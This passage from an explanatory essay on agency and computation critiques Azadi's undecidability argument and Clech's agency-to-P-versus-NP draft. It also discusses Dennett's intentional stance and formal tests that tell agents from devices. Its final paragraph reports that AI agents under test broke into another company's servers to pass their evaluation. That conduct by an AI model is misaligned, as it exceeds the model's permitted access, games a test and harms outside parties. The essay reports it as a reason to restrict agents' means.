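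The proof also depends on a premise that the theorem doesn't state. Azadi first argues that an autonomous agent that "aims to achieve arbitrary goal states" must be as powerful as a universal Turing machine. To show this, Azadi uses a universal machine's rules as the agent's decision rule and the environment as the machine's tape. This proves that a universal agent can meet the three conditions, but not that every agent meeting them is universal.

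The argument from agency to undecidability depends on what "arbitrary goals" means. An agent can aim at something it has no way of achieving, so the formal version requires that the agent *can* achieve arbitrary goals. No computer can do this if the goals include correctly answering every halting question. If they include only what some program can produce, the premise amounts to assuming that the agent can do whatever a universal machine can, and undecidability follows from Turing's theorem without any appeal to autonomy. The premise also excludes people, who achieve only a limited range of goals.

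Azadi's definition of irreducibility has a separate fault. It uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(*y* | *x*), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs *y* when given *x*. A process P is irreducible, on this definition, if there is a constant *c* such that for almost all inputs *i*

K(P(*i*) | *i*) ≥ (running time of P on *i*) − *c*.

But P itself has a program of fixed length that outputs P(*i*) when given *i*, so the left side never exceeds that length, apart from a constant for the choice of programming language, however long P runs. If a program for Rule 30 takes 1,000 bits, the left side stays at or below about 1,000 bits even when the running time reaches trillions of steps. No process whose running time keeps growing can meet the definition. A program that always prints "yes" after one step meets it with *c* = 1.

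The definition compares the length of a program with its running time, but a very short program can run for a very long time. Azadi makes the same mistake in claiming that the history of an irreducible deterministic system gains a constant amount of new information at every step. The rule, the starting state and the number of steps determine the whole history. The number one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, and doubling the number of steps adds one more digit.

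Two other parts of the argument fail. Azadi claims in one lemma that a program can decide every question about the behaviour of machines weaker than Turing machines, but no program can determine for every pushdown automaton, a finite machine with a stack for memory, whether it accepts all possible inputs. Azadi's derivation of irreducibility from undecidability also requires a way to confirm that an event will never happen, which a faster simulation wouldn't provide.

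Azadi also says that AI systems can't have genuine autonomy, however complex they are. But an ordinary AI agent keeps notes, chooses actions by its own rules, and reads and writes files, so it meets all three conditions. To exclude it, Azadi adds requirements that the theorems don't use, such as actions that nobody could list in advance.

### From agency to P and NP

*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) argues in the opposite direction, from a definition of agency to a conclusion about computation. It is a draft (version 0.17, dated 23 September) and hasn't been peer reviewed.

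Clech's definition requires that several options fit the agent's situation, that earlier causes don't fix which one happens, that nobody connected with the decision already has an exact prediction, and that the agent is the source of the choice. Deterministic machines fail this definition no matter how much computation is needed to predict them. John the cook would also fail it, even if every simulation of him had to contain his thoughts.

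To get from this definition to computation, Clech adds three main assumptions:

- Installing a silent predictor that influences nothing can't make a free act unfree.
- Any prediction method that runs in polynomial time, as the methods for problems in P do, could be installed in this way.
- Every act leaves a short record that a computer can check quickly, and no valid record exists for any choice except the actual one.

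An exact prediction inside the system would make the act unfree by definition, so the first two assumptions imply that no polynomial-time method predicts these acts. Adding the third assumption implies that valid records are easy to check but hard to find, which would mean that P is not equal to NP.

If P equals NP, no agents of this kind exist, so proving that people are such agents would require proving that P does not equal NP, which is an open problem in mathematics. Clech doesn't claim to have proved that people are, and accepts that no finite amount of behaviour could prove it.

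The assumption about records is also hard to combine with an open choice. If only the actual choice has a valid record, a slow predictor could test every possible record before the act and find the choice that has a valid one. Clech proves that the choices are computable in this way, but holds that a computable regularity needn't be a cause. The argument is consistent only if nobody could install the slow predictor beforehand, although every fast one is supposed to be installable.

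### Agents as things that goals predict

Dennett bases his account of agency on successful prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can calculate the behaviour of its circuits from physics, work through its program, or assume that it wants to win and ask what a good player would do. He calls the last method the intentional stance. On his account, something is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and desires reliably predicts its behaviour.

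Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict people only by calculating the motion of their particles. In his example, a woman learns by phone that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, so she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and can't see how the human did it.

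Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a "device" directly by how its inputs lead to outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

In a simplified version, a robot moves around a room of 64 squares, and an observer sees it make 20 moves from 20 different squares, always along a shortest route to its charger. If the robot were a device with a direction picked at random for each square, the chance of these moves would be one in 4^20, or 2^40. Suppose instead that it is an agent taking a shortest route to a goal, which is equally likely to be any of the 64 squares, and that it picks at random when two directions are equally short. The chance is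 then at least one in 64 × 2^20, or 2^26. If both descriptions were equally plausible at the start, the agent description is now at least 2^14, or about 16,000, times as probable as the other.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer compares. The law of gravity predicts the motion of a ball in a bowl just as well as a goal of reaching the bottom does, so attributing that goal to the ball doesn't improve the prediction.

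*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

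The tests often disagree:

| | Meets Azadi's three conditions? | Do goals predict it better than a simple mechanical description? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | no | no | no |
| A vending machine | yes | no | no |
| A chess program with fixed rules | yes | yes | no |
| A program that keeps learning from its results | yes | yes | yes |

### Unpredictable moves and predictable aims

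If an agent is something whose behaviour can be predicted from goals with little computation, a wholly irreducible machine wouldn't look like an agent. A machine is wholly irreducible here if even rough forecasts of it fail unless someone runs it, which is a stronger condition than irreducibility. An observer then couldn't use any goal to predict the machine's behaviour better than chance, and would have no reason to think it had one. This is nearly the reverse of Azadi's view. If a machine is effectively free of an observer on every question, because predicting anything about it takes more computation than the answer is worth, that observer has very little evidence that it is an agent.

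The test of Kenton and colleagues doesn't directly have this consequence. Rule 30 fails it because its rule table stays the same whatever its cells are connected to, not because it is hard to predict. A learning program could pass even if its individual moves were irreducible. In practice, though, an observer still has to recognise that a change in the program's behaviour is an adaptation, which is easier if the new behaviour serves a recognisable goal.

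The conflict mostly disappears once we specify what is hard to predict. Suppose a delivery robot has to go ten squares east and ten squares north. It chooses each move by reading the next digit of Rule 30's centre column, starting at the millionth row, with 1 for east and 0 for north. Once it has made all ten moves in one direction, it makes the rest in the other. There are 184,756 possible routes. If there is no shortcut for computing Rule 30, finding the route in advance takes about a trillion lookups in the rule's table. But anyone who knows the destination knows where the robot will be after 20 moves.

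The destination is a coarse-grained description of the robot's behaviour, because it keeps the outcome and leaves out the path. Such descriptions work well for agents because agents correct their course. A walker who finds a road closed, for example, takes another road to the same destination. This correction is again a form of feedback, and it lets an observer predict the outcome even without being able to predict the path.

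Greater skill can make a player's moves harder to predict while making the result easier to predict. A beginner can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can safely predict that it will win.

Dennett gives a more extreme case in *Real Patterns* (1991). The Game of Life is a two-dimensional cellular automaton that is universal, so somebody could in principle build a pattern that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by updating a vast number of cells or by working out which move is best. The second method is sometimes wrong, but it takes a tiny fraction of the computation, and it can predict moves even though every cell follows a simple rule that has nothing to do with chess.

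An observer who can predict an agent's aim may still need to restrict its means, because the agent can pursue that aim in harmful ways that are hard to predict. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers to try to pass their test. Anyone could have guessed that they would try to pass, but the break-in would have been much harder to foresee.
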